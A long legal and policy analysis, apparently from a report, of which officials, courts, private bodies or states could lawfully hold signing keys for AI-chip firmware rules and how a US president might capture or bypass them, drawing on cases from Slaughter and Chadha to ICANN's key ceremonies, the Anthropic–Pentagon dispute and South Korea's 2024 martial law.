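Even a valid appointment might not keep him in office. According to the Congressional Research Service, one question *Slaughter* raises is whether a president can directly remove an inferior officer whom a court appointed. In July 2025 federal judges in New Jersey declined to keep Alina Habba, Trump's choice, as the state's temporary US attorney and appointed Desiree Grace. The Attorney General announced Grace's dismissal the same day. The law on US attorneys expressly lets the president remove them, so the episode did not test whether Congress may forbid such a dismissal. But it shows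 that appointment by judges gives an official little security unless a valid law also protects her from removal.

### A court that hears one side

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court already approves executive action in advance, many times a year and mostly in secret. Congress created it in 1978 after investigations found that intelligence agencies had spied on Americans for political reasons. Before wiretapping a suspected foreign agent in the United States, the Justice Department must ordinarily persuade one of the court's judges that there is probable cause for the suspicion.

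The chief justice alone chooses the court's 11 judges from among sitting district judges, and each serves a single term of up to seven years. A president therefore cannot pack the court or threaten its members with dismissal, though one person has great influence over its membership. In 2013, Republican presidents had appointed ten of the 11 to the federal bench.

The court rarely refuses an application outright. By the government's older count, it turned down 11 of nearly 34,000 between 1979 and 2012. That count leaves out much of what happens before a final application. The government usually sends a draft about a week ahead, the court's lawyers question it, and the Justice Department may rewrite or withdraw it. Reggie Walton, then the presiding judge, told the Senate that 24.4 per cent of the matters submitted in three months of 2013 had changed substantively. More recent statistics from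 the courts' administrative office include many of these changes. The figures for 2018 were:

| Outcome in 2018 | Applications | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Granted as submitted | 985 | 74.7% |
| Modified | 261 | 19.8% |
| Refused in part | 42 | 3.2% |
| Refused in full | 30 | 2.3% |
| Total | 1,318 | 100% |

The judges and their staff clearly read what they receive, but they have more trouble detecting what the government leaves out. In 2016 and 2017 four judges in succession approved surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to Trump's campaign. The Justice Department's inspector general later found 17 significant errors and omissions in the applications, including the omission of facts that weakened the case against Page. An FBI lawyer pleaded guilty to making a false statement after altering an email about Page's past relationship with another agency. No one had appeared in court on Page's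 behalf to point out what was missing.

Hearing only one side can also affect how judges interpret the law. From 2006 the surveillance court let the National Security Agency collect records of most Americans' telephone calls, and more than a dozen judges renewed the orders. After Edward Snowden revealed the programme in 2013, opponents could argue against it in open court, and in 2015 an appeals court held that the statute had never authorised it. The point was not obvious, since the trial judge in the same case had ruled for the government, but the surveillance court had approved the programme for years without hearing the opposing argument.

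Congress responded in 2015 by telling the court to appoint outside lawyers in cases that raise new or significant legal questions, unless the judge finds it inappropriate. A court that reviewed chip rules would need someone to argue against them more often than that, and engineers to compare the firmware with the written rule. Most chip rules could be public, so chip owners could argue against them. But an urgent security repair might have to stay secret until chips had installed it, and the judge would then need an opposing lawyer with a security clearance.

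### The judge's countersignature

Suppose a statute caps training runs, lets the Commerce Department adjust the cap within a stated range, and forbids exemptions for particular projects. Commerce writes and signs each rule. Chips also require the signature of a judge on a special court, whose members the chief justice selects, as with the surveillance court. The judge checks that the proper official adopted the rule, that Commerce followed the required procedure, and that the cap in the firmware is within the range. If she refuses to sign, the old rule stays in force until it expires.

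The president now tells Commerce to exempt a data centre working on his own project. The secretary signs, but the judge refuses because the statute forbids such exemptions, so the chips reject the file.

| Route to capture | Commerce's signature | Judge's countersignature |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the holder | Open: the president can dismiss the secretary | Blocked: he cannot dismiss a judge |
| Directing the holder | Open: he can order the secretary to sign | Blocked: he cannot give a judge orders |
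| Paralysing the holder | Open: Commerce can submit nothing | Open: the judge has nothing to sign |
| Seizing the key | Open: the module is in his own department | Harder, but marshals guard the building |
| Bypassing the holder | Open: he can press the manufacturer to load other keys | Open, for the same reason |

The attorney general's reading of the statute does not bind the judge, but the judge can refuse only what is unlawful. If the statute lets Commerce double the cap for everyone, the president can have Commerce do so, even if the judge thinks it very unwise.

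The most serious gap is that if renewals need both signatures, the president can let the chips lock by telling Commerce to send the court nothing. An owner could sue over a missed statutory deadline, but the rule might expire before a judge ordered Commerce to act. The statute could instead let the judge extend the old rule alone. That would keep the chips running but make her look more like an administrator than a judge.

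Emergencies need an exception too. Surveillance law lets the attorney general approve an urgent wiretap and apply to the court within seven days. Commerce could similarly be allowed to issue a security repair on its own signature for seven days. The chips would have to reject a second emergency update that lacked the judge's signature, or a president could string together several weeks of exemptions. They would also have to keep emergency updates from changing the list of signers.

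No court has ruled on a scheme like this for commercial regulations, so any prediction is inference. After *Slaughter*, the government would argue that issuing a chip rule is executive power and that the president cannot be required to get a judge's permission to use it. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton's warning against a president who is subject to the "control and co-operation of others", and a required countersignature comes close to that. But *Slaughter* concerned officials who use the president's power, while the judge would only decide whether the president had stayed within the law.

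A chip company could also object that approving a draft rule is not a judge's job, because federal courts decide disputes between opposing parties and here there might be no dispute. Search warrants and wiretap orders are long-standing exceptions, but they apply the law to a particular person or place. A closer precedent is a 2008 law that had the surveillance court review, usually once a year, the government's general procedures for targeting foreigners abroad. In *United States v. Muhtorov* (2021), an appeals court rejected the argument that this review amounted to unconstitutional advice. But one ruling about foreign surveillance is weak support for having judges approve business regulation, especially since one of the three judges dissented on that point.

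Courts would be most likely to uphold the scheme if the judge asked only whether the rule was lawful, heard from a real opponent, and gave a decision that only a higher court could reverse. In *Hayburn's Case* (1792), judges objected to ruling on veterans' pensions partly because the secretary of war could revise their decisions. A judge who could refuse rules she thought unsafe would almost certainly be making policy, so that version would probably fail.

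If the Supreme Court struck down the countersignature requirement, existing chips would still require a countersignature. Judges would then have to sign every file automatically or give their key to Commerce. Designers could avoid this by giving the court a key that can only restore the previous rule, to be used after an owner wins a lawsuit against an update. This design would be easier to defend, because ordering a remedy in a decided case is ordinary judicial work. But the president's exemption would stay in effect until somebody learned of it, sued and won.

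### Why Congress cannot keep a veto

Congress might want to check each update itself, for example by letting either house cancel a chip rule or by giving a committee the second key. The main obstacle is *INS v. Chadha* (1983).

Jagdish Chadha, a student born in Kenya, had stayed in the United States after his visa expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation because of hardship, but the statute let either house of Congress reverse that decision. In December 1975 the House did so by a resolution that passed without debate or a recorded vote. The Supreme Court held this unconstitutional because the resolution changed Chadha's legal rights and was therefore lawmaking. To make law, both houses must pass the same measure and send it to the president, who may veto it.

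Justice Byron White objected in dissent that Congress had used the legislative veto to keep some control over the powers it gave away. Without it, he wrote, Congress would have to write impossibly detailed laws or leave important choices to officials. Although his dissent is not binding, the objection is strong for chip rules, which must change faster than Congress normally legislates.

Using cryptography would not change the result. A committee chair who withheld a required cryptographic signature would cancel a rule as effectively as the House's resolution cancelled Chadha's reprieve. In 1991 the Court struck down another indirect form of congressional veto, in which a board of nine members of Congress could block major decisions at Washington's airports. The Court reasoned that if the veto was executive power, agents of Congress could not use it, and if it was legislative power, Congress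 had to pass a law.

Congress can still cancel a chip rule by joint resolution, but the president can veto that, as he can under the arms-sales model behind the AI OVERWATCH Act. Congress would do better to provide that no rule outside the statutory range takes effect until a new law approves it. The president would then need majorities in both houses to loosen the limit, and his veto would not help him. This would be legally sound but too slow for routine updates, so those within the range would still need an official to sign them.

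### The Comptroller General

Congress might give the key to the Comptroller General, who runs the Government Accountability Office (GAO) and audits the government for Congress. The president appoints the Comptroller General with the Senate's consent, after congressional leaders recommend candidates. The term is 15 years, and the president cannot dismiss the Comptroller General during it, though Congress can do so by joint resolution for causes listed in law.

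In *Bowsher v. Synar*, the Court struck down, seven to two, an arrangement in which the Comptroller General calculated automatic budget cuts, because an officer whom Congress can remove may not execute the laws. White, dissenting again, pointed out that Congress could rarely dismiss the Comptroller General on its own, since the president can veto a joint resolution, and that Congress had never tried to. The majority thought the power to remove him was enough to make him subservient to Congress.

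*Bowsher* and *Slaughter* together leave almost no way to protect an official who signs off on chip rules from being dismissed. Congress may not keep the power to dismiss an officer who enforces the law against private companies, and it may not limit the president's power to do so. The Comptroller General is protected from removal by the president only while he does no such enforcement. *The End of the Independent Agency*, an analysis by the law firm Sidley, argues that Congress can still restrict presidential removal at the GAO because the office belongs to the legislative branch. That is a sensible inference from *Slaughter*, but the Court did not hold it.

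The GAO could therefore audit the signer by comparing every signed file with the record of the decision behind it and reporting any mismatch to Congress. It showed some independence from the executive in May 2025, when it refused to accept a team from DOGE on the ground that the GAO is a legislative agency. Getting records from an unwilling White House is harder. The GAO's head, the Comptroller General, sued Vice President Dick Cheney in 2002 for the records of an energy task force, but a judge dismissed the case because the Comptroller General had not suffered the kind of injury that lets someone sue.

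An automatic public log of signatures would help because the GAO would not have to ask for each one. But if chips could not install a file until the GAO approved its log entry, the GAO could veto the rules, and *Bowsher* would probably apply again.

### The Register of Copyrights

Congress does not choose the head of every agency in the legislative branch. The Congressional Research Service counted nine such agencies after a change in the law in December 2023. The president appoints the heads of three with the Senate's consent, and Congress appoints the heads of three others. One of the president's appointees, the Librarian of Congress, appoints the Register of Copyrights, who runs the Copyright Office and advises Congress on copyright law.

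The Register, Shira Perlmutter, has been fighting her dismissal since May 2025, and her case tests how far being housed in the legislative branch protects an official with executive duties. Trump first fired the Librarian, Carla Hayden. Perlmutter's office then released a report suggesting that AI developers would probably need licences for some of the copyrighted works they use in training. A day later, she received an email dismissing her, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court says nation's top copyright official can keep job for now*. Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian. Fritze (2026) recounts in *Library of Congress official Trump tried to fire can keep her job* that several of the president's allies arrived at the library with a letter putting them in charge, but staff declined to recognise them.

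A district judge refused to keep Perlmutter in office during her lawsuit, but in September 2025 an appeals panel voted two to one to restore her temporarily. Judge Florence Pan reasoned that the Register's main job is to advise Congress and that only a Librarian confirmed by the Senate can remove her. Pan also thought Blanche's appointment was probably unlawful. The government replied that the Register has executive functions, such as meeting foreign governments about copyright, and that Congress cannot have its own officers execute the laws. The government could cite a 2012 decision in which the same appeals court treated the library as part of the executive branch when it regulates copyright.

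The Supreme Court waited until it had decided *Slaughter* and *Cook* before acting on the government's request to remove a Library of Congress official, SCOTUSblog reported. On 30 June 2026, the day after those rulings, it refused the request in a two-sentence order. Roll Call's *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job* (2026) notes that the order leaves open whether the president can remove officials at the library.

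Perlmutter has since asked the appeals court to overturn the district judge's original refusal, arguing that *Cook* undercuts his reasoning (Moreno 2026, *Copyright Chief Says Cook Ruling Bolsters Firing Challenge*). On 1 October, while she was still in office, the administration answered that *Cook* does not entitle her to stay (Lidgett 2026, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*). The district judge had meanwhile paused the main case because a pending bill could have an "obvious effect" on it (Moreno, *Copyright Chief Firing Fight Paused Over Pending Legislation*).

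A win for Perlmutter might not help a chip signer much. If she wins because her main job is advising Congress, an official whose main job is signing rules for companies could not use the precedent. If she wins because Blanche was never validly the acting Librarian, the ruling would help mainly when a president installs a temporary superior to fire a subordinate he cannot fire directly.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Legislative Branch Agencies Clarification Act* may settle the matter before the courts do. Under the bill, the president would appoint the Register with the Senate's consent. Eight committee leaders would first recommend three candidates, but the president would not have to choose any of them. The House passed the bill by voice vote on 8 June 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Passes Bill to Move Copyright Office to Executive Branch* (2026), and it was still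 pending in late September. It will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before this Congress ends in January 2027.

The bill would give the president no role in appointing or removing the Librarian. The Senate majority and minority leaders, the Speaker and the House minority leader would make both decisions by majority vote. Three of the four would have to agree, and each party normally supplies two, so neither party could act alone. That method would suit a body that audits chip signatures for Congress, but not the signer, because the Supreme Court held in *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976) that congressional leaders may not appoint officials who enforce the law.

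## Private bodies and state governments as holders of the keys

*Slaughter* gives the president control over officials who use federal executive power, but it does not let him fire the board of a private company or a state's utility commissioners. If such a body held the update key, its leaders would have job protection that Congress probably can no longer give a federal chip commissioner. However, the Constitution limits the power Congress can give such bodies, and a president can still pressure people he cannot fire.

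### The key to the internet's root

The domain name system, or DNS, translates a name such as example.org into the numerical address of a computer. Its top level is the root zone, a file that lists who runs .com, .uk and every other ending. Forged entries could send people to false websites, so the file has carried digital signatures since 2010. ICANN, a California nonprofit that coordinates internet names, keeps the key that the other signatures depend on.

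That key signs a working key, which signs the root zone. Verisign, which maintains the root zone, generates the working key, according to the hosting company Stackscale. Resolvers, the computers that look up names for users, store the public half of ICANN's key and check signatures against it, much as a flexHEG processor would check an update.

ICANN uses its key at a *signing ceremony*. There are usually four a year, and each typically approves working keys for three months, according to *Key Signing Ceremonies* by IANA, the part of ICANN that manages the root. The equipment is in guarded facilities in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia. ICANN staff open the safes and follow a script, but they also need *crypto officers*, volunteers from the internet's technical community who do not work for ICANN or Verisign. Each site has seven officers, and at least three must take part because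 the signing module needs three smart cards. Each card is in a safe-deposit box at the site, and an officer carries the key to that box. One officer wrote for LACNIC, the internet address registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, that four officers took part in the April 2025 ceremony.

ICANN broadcasts its root key ceremonies publicly and admits a few observers in person, according to IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 59*. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a participant's account, describes staff working in an inner secure zone while witnesses watch. A chip authority could use the same method for routine updates, which would make it much harder for a president to obtain a secret exemption through the normal process.

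ICANN also signs weeks in advance. It approved the working key for July to September 2026 on 30 April (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 61*) and the one for October to December on 12 August (IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62*), which left 62 and 50 days to repeat a failed ceremony. If a chip authority signed renewals that early, a short loss of quorum would do no harm. But an owner who already had the signed renewal could keep operating under the old rule after the authority tightened it.

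The crypto officers are a weaker check than they appear. In April 2020, when the pandemic stopped most of them from travelling, officers mailed their box keys to ICANN, and staff used the cards on their behalf, signing for nine months instead of the usual three. This was a sensible response to an emergency, but it showed that the officers' veto depends on ICANN following its own procedures, since ICANN controls the building.

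### What changed in 2016

Until 1 October 2016, ICANN managed the internet's root zone under a contract with the US Commerce Department, which checked each change before Verisign published it. The department gave up that check when the contract ended. New bylaws let the Empowered Community, a group of internet organisations and government representatives, remove ICANN's directors. Four states sued to stop the handover, but a federal judge refused to block it.

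The signing equipment did not move, and ICANN is still a California corporation that must obey American courts and sanctions. No president since 2016 has publicly tried to force it to sign something. In March 2022 ICANN rejected the Ukrainian government's request to disconnect Russia's domains, saying it had to remain neutral, but Ukraine had no legal power over it.

ICANN's independence also rests on consent that resolver operators can withdraw and chip owners could not. A resolver's operator can decide which public key to trust. While ICANN was replacing its root key in 2025, a Verisign researcher found that about 90 per cent of resolvers had accepted the new one, LACNIC reported. If a president captured the root key and used it to forge entries, operators could stop trusting it. The owner of a flexHEG chip could not do the same, because the chip is designed to bind owners who would rather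 not obey. Imposing rules on unwilling companies normally requires a law, and the Constitution restricts laws that give private bodies that power.

### Power over competitors

The Congressional Research Service's *The Private Nondelegation Doctrine* (2026) traces these restrictions to *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936). Congress had let the largest coal producers and the miners agree on wages and hours that would bind smaller producers. The Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the people making the rules had interests opposed to those of the people bound by them. Nvidia's competitors could make the same complaint if Congress let Nvidia sign binding rules for every company's chips.

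Congress rewrote the coal law so that boards of producers only proposed prices, while a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. The Court upheld that version in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940) because the boards worked under the commission. It applied the same principle in 2025, when it upheld the telephone and internet subsidy programme. A private company calculates the programme's costs, but its figures have no effect until the Federal Communications Commission accepts them. The challengers said the commission rubber-stamped the company's work, but the Court answered that the agency's approval was enough, "regardless of how freely given".

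A private body could therefore lawfully write chip rules and even keep the update key, provided a federal agency had the final decision. But a president who can dismiss the agency's heads would control the scheme through them, since he could have them reject the private body's rules or substitute his own.

Congress might try to escape this by creating a corporation and declaring it private, as it did with Amtrak, the passenger railway. The statute said Amtrak was not a government agency, but in 1995 the Supreme Court held that it was part of the government for free-speech purposes, because Congress had created it for public ends and permanently reserved the government's power to appoint most of its directors. In 2015 the Court reached the same result in a dispute over Amtrak's role in setting performance standards that affected freight railways. It ignored the statute's label and looked at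 who controlled the company's board, mission and budget.

A chip corporation with a board chosen by the president would probably count as governmental too, so the president could probably dismiss its directors as easily as other federal officers. If Congress instead let universities and engineering societies choose the directors, the corporation would look more private, but it would then need an agency to oversee it. Neither version gives the corporation both final authority over companies and independence from the president.

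### Horseshoes and the FTC

A 2020 law on horse racing has tested how much supervision a private regulator needs. It let a private nonprofit, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's supervision. At first the FTC could consider only whether a proposed rule was consistent with the statute. When people objected to the Authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC said it could not question the Authority's policy choices. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck down the arrangement because the FTC lacked that power. Congress then authorized the FTC to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the rules.

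Judge Stuart Kyle Duncan explained in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* that this fixed the problem with making rules but not the problem with enforcing them. The Authority could still search, fine and sue without asking the FTC first. The FTC could reverse a fine on appeal, but the penalty might already have taken effect by then. Duncan's court therefore held the enforcement provisions unconstitutional in June 2026.

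The Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, had upheld them six months earlier. It thought later review by the FTC was enough, at least for a challenge to the whole statute, and noted that the FTC could make a rule requiring the Authority to get permission before acting. The government agrees with the Sixth Circuit and has asked the Supreme Court to overturn the Fifth Circuit's decision. The Congressional Research Service reported that the petitions were pending in early September.

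A private signer that decided on its own to let one company's renewal lapse would be in a weaker position than the Authority. The lapse would lock the company's chips before any agency had reviewed the decision, so the decision would fail the Fifth Circuit's test. It might be upheld under the Sixth Circuit's approach if the company could appeal quickly, but the agency hearing the appeal could order the signer to renew.

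The president can now dismiss the FTC's commissioners. This hardly matters for rules about horseshoes, but the same structure would not protect a cap on AI training runs from a president who wanted to lift it.

Chipmakers could avoid the problem by voluntarily agreeing to let an outside body sign updates and to sell their chips on that condition. The body would have no government power, so the coal and horseracing cases would not apply. This might work well for security repairs, which owners want. It would work less well for a cap that makes the chips less useful, because buyers could choose a maker outside the agreement. Rivals who jointly restrict their customers also risk an antitrust lawsuit.

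### What a president could demand of a company

Even a keyholder with no official power would have to obey laws that let the president give orders to companies. The president could use those laws to make the keyholder sign, or to bypass it by giving orders to the chipmaker.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept contracts he considers necessary for national defence and to fill them before other orders. Deliberate refusal is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. Many of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, as it has done many times. If a chipmaker already sold processors without the training cap to some customers, the president could probably make it fill the Pentagon's orders first. It is much less clear that he could make the company design a new version or sign a file it had never offered to anyone. Commerce Department regulations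 let a supplier reject an order for something it does not supply, or from a customer who will not accept its regular terms. A signer that offered every owner the same rules could rely on both exceptions, but Commerce could try to rewrite the regulations.

The Act also protects a company from damages for anything it does to comply with an order. A signer bound by contract to refuse exemptions could therefore grant one if ordered to, without owing the other parties damages, which removes a good legal reason to resist.

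The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 lets a president who has declared an emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad block or regulate dealings in property in which a foreign country or person has an interest. He might use it to forbid an American body to sign renewals for Chinese-owned chips, or to freeze the assets of the body's foreign officers. The Act's wording also allows him to "direct and compel" some transactions, but the Act would be hard to use if the signer and chip owner were American and the rule purely domestic. In 2020 federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because the Act exempts personal communications and informational materials, and in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that it does not authorise tariffs. No court has decided whether a signed firmware file counts as informational material.

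The closest legal test of compelled signing came in a criminal investigation in February 2016, when a judge ordered Apple to help the FBI unlock an attacker's iPhone by writing software without some of the phone's security features. The phone would accept only software signed by Apple, so the FBI needed the company's key as well as its engineers. Apple objected that the order exceeded the judge's power under a 1789 statute and forced the company to express something it did not believe. The FBI dropped the case in March after buying another way into the phone, so nobody knows whether a court can make a company use its signing key against its own policy. A chip statute could settle the question either way.

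### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began in late 2025 shows what happens when a president puts commercial pressure on an AI company. Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War. The contract barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons operate without human control. The department told Anthropic to remove these restrictions and permit "all lawful uses".

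The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes the dispute between Anthropic and the Defense Department. Anthropic said that its models were not reliable enough for autonomous killing and that existing surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. It offered to help the department move to another supplier. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called the concerns understandable but said other suppliers had not raised them and would never have a veto over the department. On 24 February 2026 he gave the company three days to agree to provide its models without restrictions. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label intended for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply.

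Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth never carried out the threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court had to decide whether it would have worked.

Two statutes allow the label, and Hegseth used both. Anthropic (2026) explained in an appeal brief that it had to challenge them in separate courts, which reached opposite results.

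| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | A 2010 law on military procurement | A 2018 law on federal supply chains |
| Early ruling | Suspended the label on 26 March | Refused to suspend it on 8 April |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, 27 August | Lawful by two votes to one, 25 September |

In California, Judge Rita Lin found that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it, which the First Amendment forbids, and had not given the company a chance to respond first. She saw no evidence that Anthropic might sabotage its models. Once a model is running on the department's systems, the company cannot alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it. Lin also thought it odd that the government had treated Anthropic as a danger days after considering whether to declare it essential, and noted that officials had kept negotiating with it. The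 government conceded that no statute allowed Hegseth to bar contractors from all business with Anthropic.

The Washington judges did not dispute those conclusions about motive, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). They said the 2018 law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Because the company builds restrictions into its models, they thought the department could reasonably fear that a future version would refuse authorised work. The ruling lets the department remove Claude and forbid contractors to use it in defence work, but does not bar Anthropic from the rest of the government.

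On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Varona 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government replied on 18 November that the case raises no broadly important legal question (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse predicted that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major rulings for the executive since 2018 (Morse 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

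The dispute gives some support to the case for private bodies holding the keys. Trump could not replace Anthropic's chief executive, and the company kept its two restrictions. It had its own lawyers and money, so it did not need the Justice Department to represent it, and it had a constitutional right to criticise the government. The head of a federal signing office would have none of these advantages.

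A private holder of the update key would be easier to portray as a security risk than Anthropic was. Lin relied partly on Anthropic's inability to change or disable a model after delivery, whereas a key holder could lock a military data centre by withholding a renewal. Under the Washington court's reading, the Pentagon would have to show only that the holder could and might stop the chips from doing authorised work, not that it meant harm. The concern would also be legitimate, since few governments would let a private board decide whether their military computers keep running. A statute could give military chips a separate key, but a president might then run his own project on those chips.

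A chipmaker would find it harder to resist than the holder would. Its largest customers include cloud companies with big defence contracts, and an order like Hegseth's would force them to choose between buying its chips and working for the Pentagon. Within days of his announcement, law firms warned clients that they might need to reconsider their dealings with Anthropic. Anthropic's lawsuit got the California label suspended within four weeks, but a chipmaker afraid of losing its main customers might load a different public key long before a court acted.

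Federal agencies moved even faster. The day after Trump's post, a Saturday, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to use Claude, and the Securities and Exchange Commission told staff to remove Claude from its website. Even independent commissions might reasonably follow the White House on routine software purchases, but their speed suggests that a private signer could not expect much help from an agency meant to supervise it neutrally.

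### A key in a state capital

A state could require every AI chip in its data centres to carry the public key of a state agency, and have that agency sign the rules. State constitutions can protect the agency's officials from dismissal in ways that Congress no longer can. California's governor appoints the state's utility commissioners for six-year terms, but only the legislature can remove them, by a two-thirds vote in each house, for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption.

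The president also cannot give state officials orders. In *New York v. United States* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress may not command a state to make rules for a federal programme. In *Printz v. United States* (1997), it extended this ban on *commandeering* to individual officials, after two county sheriffs objected to a federal law that required them to run background checks on gun buyers. By the same reasoning, Congress cannot order a state engineer to sign an exemption for a president's project.

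*Printz* also points to a legal risk if Congress gives a state control of a national key. Justice Antonin Scalia objected that the gun law left thousands of local officers to carry out a federal programme "without meaningful Presidential control". If a federal chip rule could take effect only with California's signature, the government would quote that sentence, together with *Slaughter*, against the arrangement. A state has a stronger legal position when it enforces its own law.

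An interstate agreement might go further. In 1980 Congress let Idaho, Montana, Oregon and Washington form a council to plan the region's electricity, with each governor appointing two members. The council's plan limits what a federal power agency can do. In *Seattle Master Builders* (1986), a federal appeals court held that the members were state officers, so the president did not have to appoint them. A similar council could hold an update key for several states with many data centres. But the decision is 40 years old and had a dissent, and the Supreme Court might rule differently after *Slaughter*.

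### How Congress can override a state

The ban on commandeering protects state officials from federal orders, but it does not protect state laws from *preemption*, the rule under the Supremacy Clause that valid federal law prevails over conflicting state law. In *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), a case about sports betting, the Court explained that Congress may not tell a state what laws to pass or keep, but may regulate private companies directly and override state rules that conflict. Congress could therefore forbid chipmakers to load any state's public key. New chips would then reject the state agency's signature, even though the agency still had its officers and its signing module.

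A president cannot do this alone, because an executive order does not repeal a state law. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed the provision by 99 to 1 on 1 July. Opponents included Republicans who wanted to keep their own states' laws on children's safety and the use of artists' voices. An attempt to attach a similar measure to that year's defence bill also failed.

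Trump then used his existing powers to issue an executive order on 11 December 2025. He directed the Justice Department to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States on the list could lose some federal broadband money. He also asked advisers to draft a federal law to override the states, and in March 2026 the White House sent Congress its recommendations. Supporters argue that companies cannot follow 50 different sets of rules and that AI development is a matter of national competition. That argument is strong for chips, since the same processor may serve customers in every state and a data centre can move its work elsewhere within minutes.

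The December order said the proposed federal law should not displace otherwise lawful state rules on several subjects, including "AI compute and data center infrastructure". The drafters probably meant electricity, land and construction, not rules built into a processor, but a state with a chip law would cite the phrase to defend it.

Broadband grants give the federal government some leverage over a state that needs the money, but only Congress can attach conditions to federal spending, and a state could sue over conditions Congress had not authorised. A large state might do without the money. In September 2025, California passed a law on the safety of advanced AI models despite the White House's opposition to state regulation. The law requires developers to report serious incidents to a state office.

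State control is weakest over the president's own projects. In *Johnson v. Maryland* (1920) the Supreme Court held that a state could not require a federal postal driver to have a state licence while delivering the mail. The same principle would make it very hard for California to require a state signature before a federal agency could use its own AI chips. In July 2025 the Energy Department chose four of its sites, in Idaho, Tennessee, Kentucky and South Carolina, for new AI data centres. A president who wanted to run an uncapped training project could use federally owned chips on federal land, and a state key would then restrain only private companies elsewhere.

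## When legal barriers are ignored: South Korea's election commission and US Treasury payments

After *Slaughter*, a president who wants to control a federal chip commission can usually dismiss its members. He would have more reason to use force against key holders he still cannot dismiss, such as Federal Reserve governors, judges, private boards and state officials. *Cook* lets a court keep a wrongly dismissed governor at work, but a president who has already taken the key can use it before the court acts.

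Two recent cases give some idea of how long that takes. In December 2024, South Korea's president sent soldiers into the computer room of the country's election commission, whose members he had no power to dismiss. Less than two months later, a new US administration opened the Treasury's payment systems to its own appointees after the career official in charge objected.

### A commission the president could not dismiss

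South Koreans wrote an election commission into their constitution in 1960, after the government rigged a presidential election and protests forced the president out. The president, parliament and the chief justice now each choose three of the National Election Commission's nine members, who serve six-year terms. A member can lose office only through impeachment or a sentence of imprisonment or worse. Even before *Slaughter*, American FTC commissioners had weaker protection against removal.

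Martial law does not remove this protection. Under martial law, the constitution lets the president take special measures affecting the executive and the courts, but the commission is part of neither.

South Korean President Yoon Suk Yeol had suspected election fraud since his opponents' large victory in the 2020 parliamentary election, according to The Korea Times (2024). On the night of 3 December 2024 he declared martial law in a televised address, citing threats from North Korea and "antistate forces".

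| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 22:27 | Yoon declares martial law |
| 22:31 | Soldiers enter the commission's headquarters in Gwacheon, south of Seoul |
| About 01:00 | Parliament votes 190 to 0 to end martial law |
| About 01:50 | The soldiers leave the headquarters |
| 04:30 | Yoon lifts martial law |

The entry time comes from opposition lawmakers who studied security camera footage. The Asia Business Daily's *Opposition Lawmakers on National Assembly's Public Administration Committee Analyze CCTV* reports that they found ten soldiers with pistols came in and six went straight to the computer room. The commission's chairman said the soldiers arrived two minutes later. On either account, they must have been waiting nearby before Yoon spoke.

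By the end of the night 297 soldiers had gone to three of the commission's sites, 120 of them to Gwacheon, according to The Asia Business Daily's *297 Martial Law Troops Deployed to Election Commission on 12.3*. Police guarded the outside of two sites with 333 live rounds ready. At headquarters the soldiers controlled the doors, took the phones of the five staff on night duty and photographed the system that holds the voter register. They stayed for about three hours and 20 minutes. The commission found no sign that they had removed anything (The Asia Business Daily's *The Election Commission*).

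### What the soldiers' orders were

The defence minister, Kim Yong-hyun, said he had sent the troops to resolve the allegations of election fraud. That would have required more than photographs, and sending soldiers into the computer room was only the first stage. A week later, Jeong Seong-woo, a general in the military's counterintelligence command, told parliament that his commander had ordered him to have the servers copied or, if that failed, taken away. Prosecutors alleged that another military intelligence unit planned to detain about 30 of the commission's staff the morning after the troops arrived and question them about fraud.

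Neither happened. Jeong said he consulted the command's legal officers, who strongly objected, and then told his teams to wait at a distance from the buildings. Parliament voted while they were waiting. Jeong had an obvious interest in describing himself as reluctant, but his teams did not take the servers.

If the building had housed an update key, the first ten soldiers might have had enough time to use it, but their success would have depended more on the staff than on them. Photographing a signing module would not reveal its key, and a careful authority would not let its night staff sign anything. The soldiers could still have removed the module or fetched the operators from their homes.

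### Parliament, then the courts

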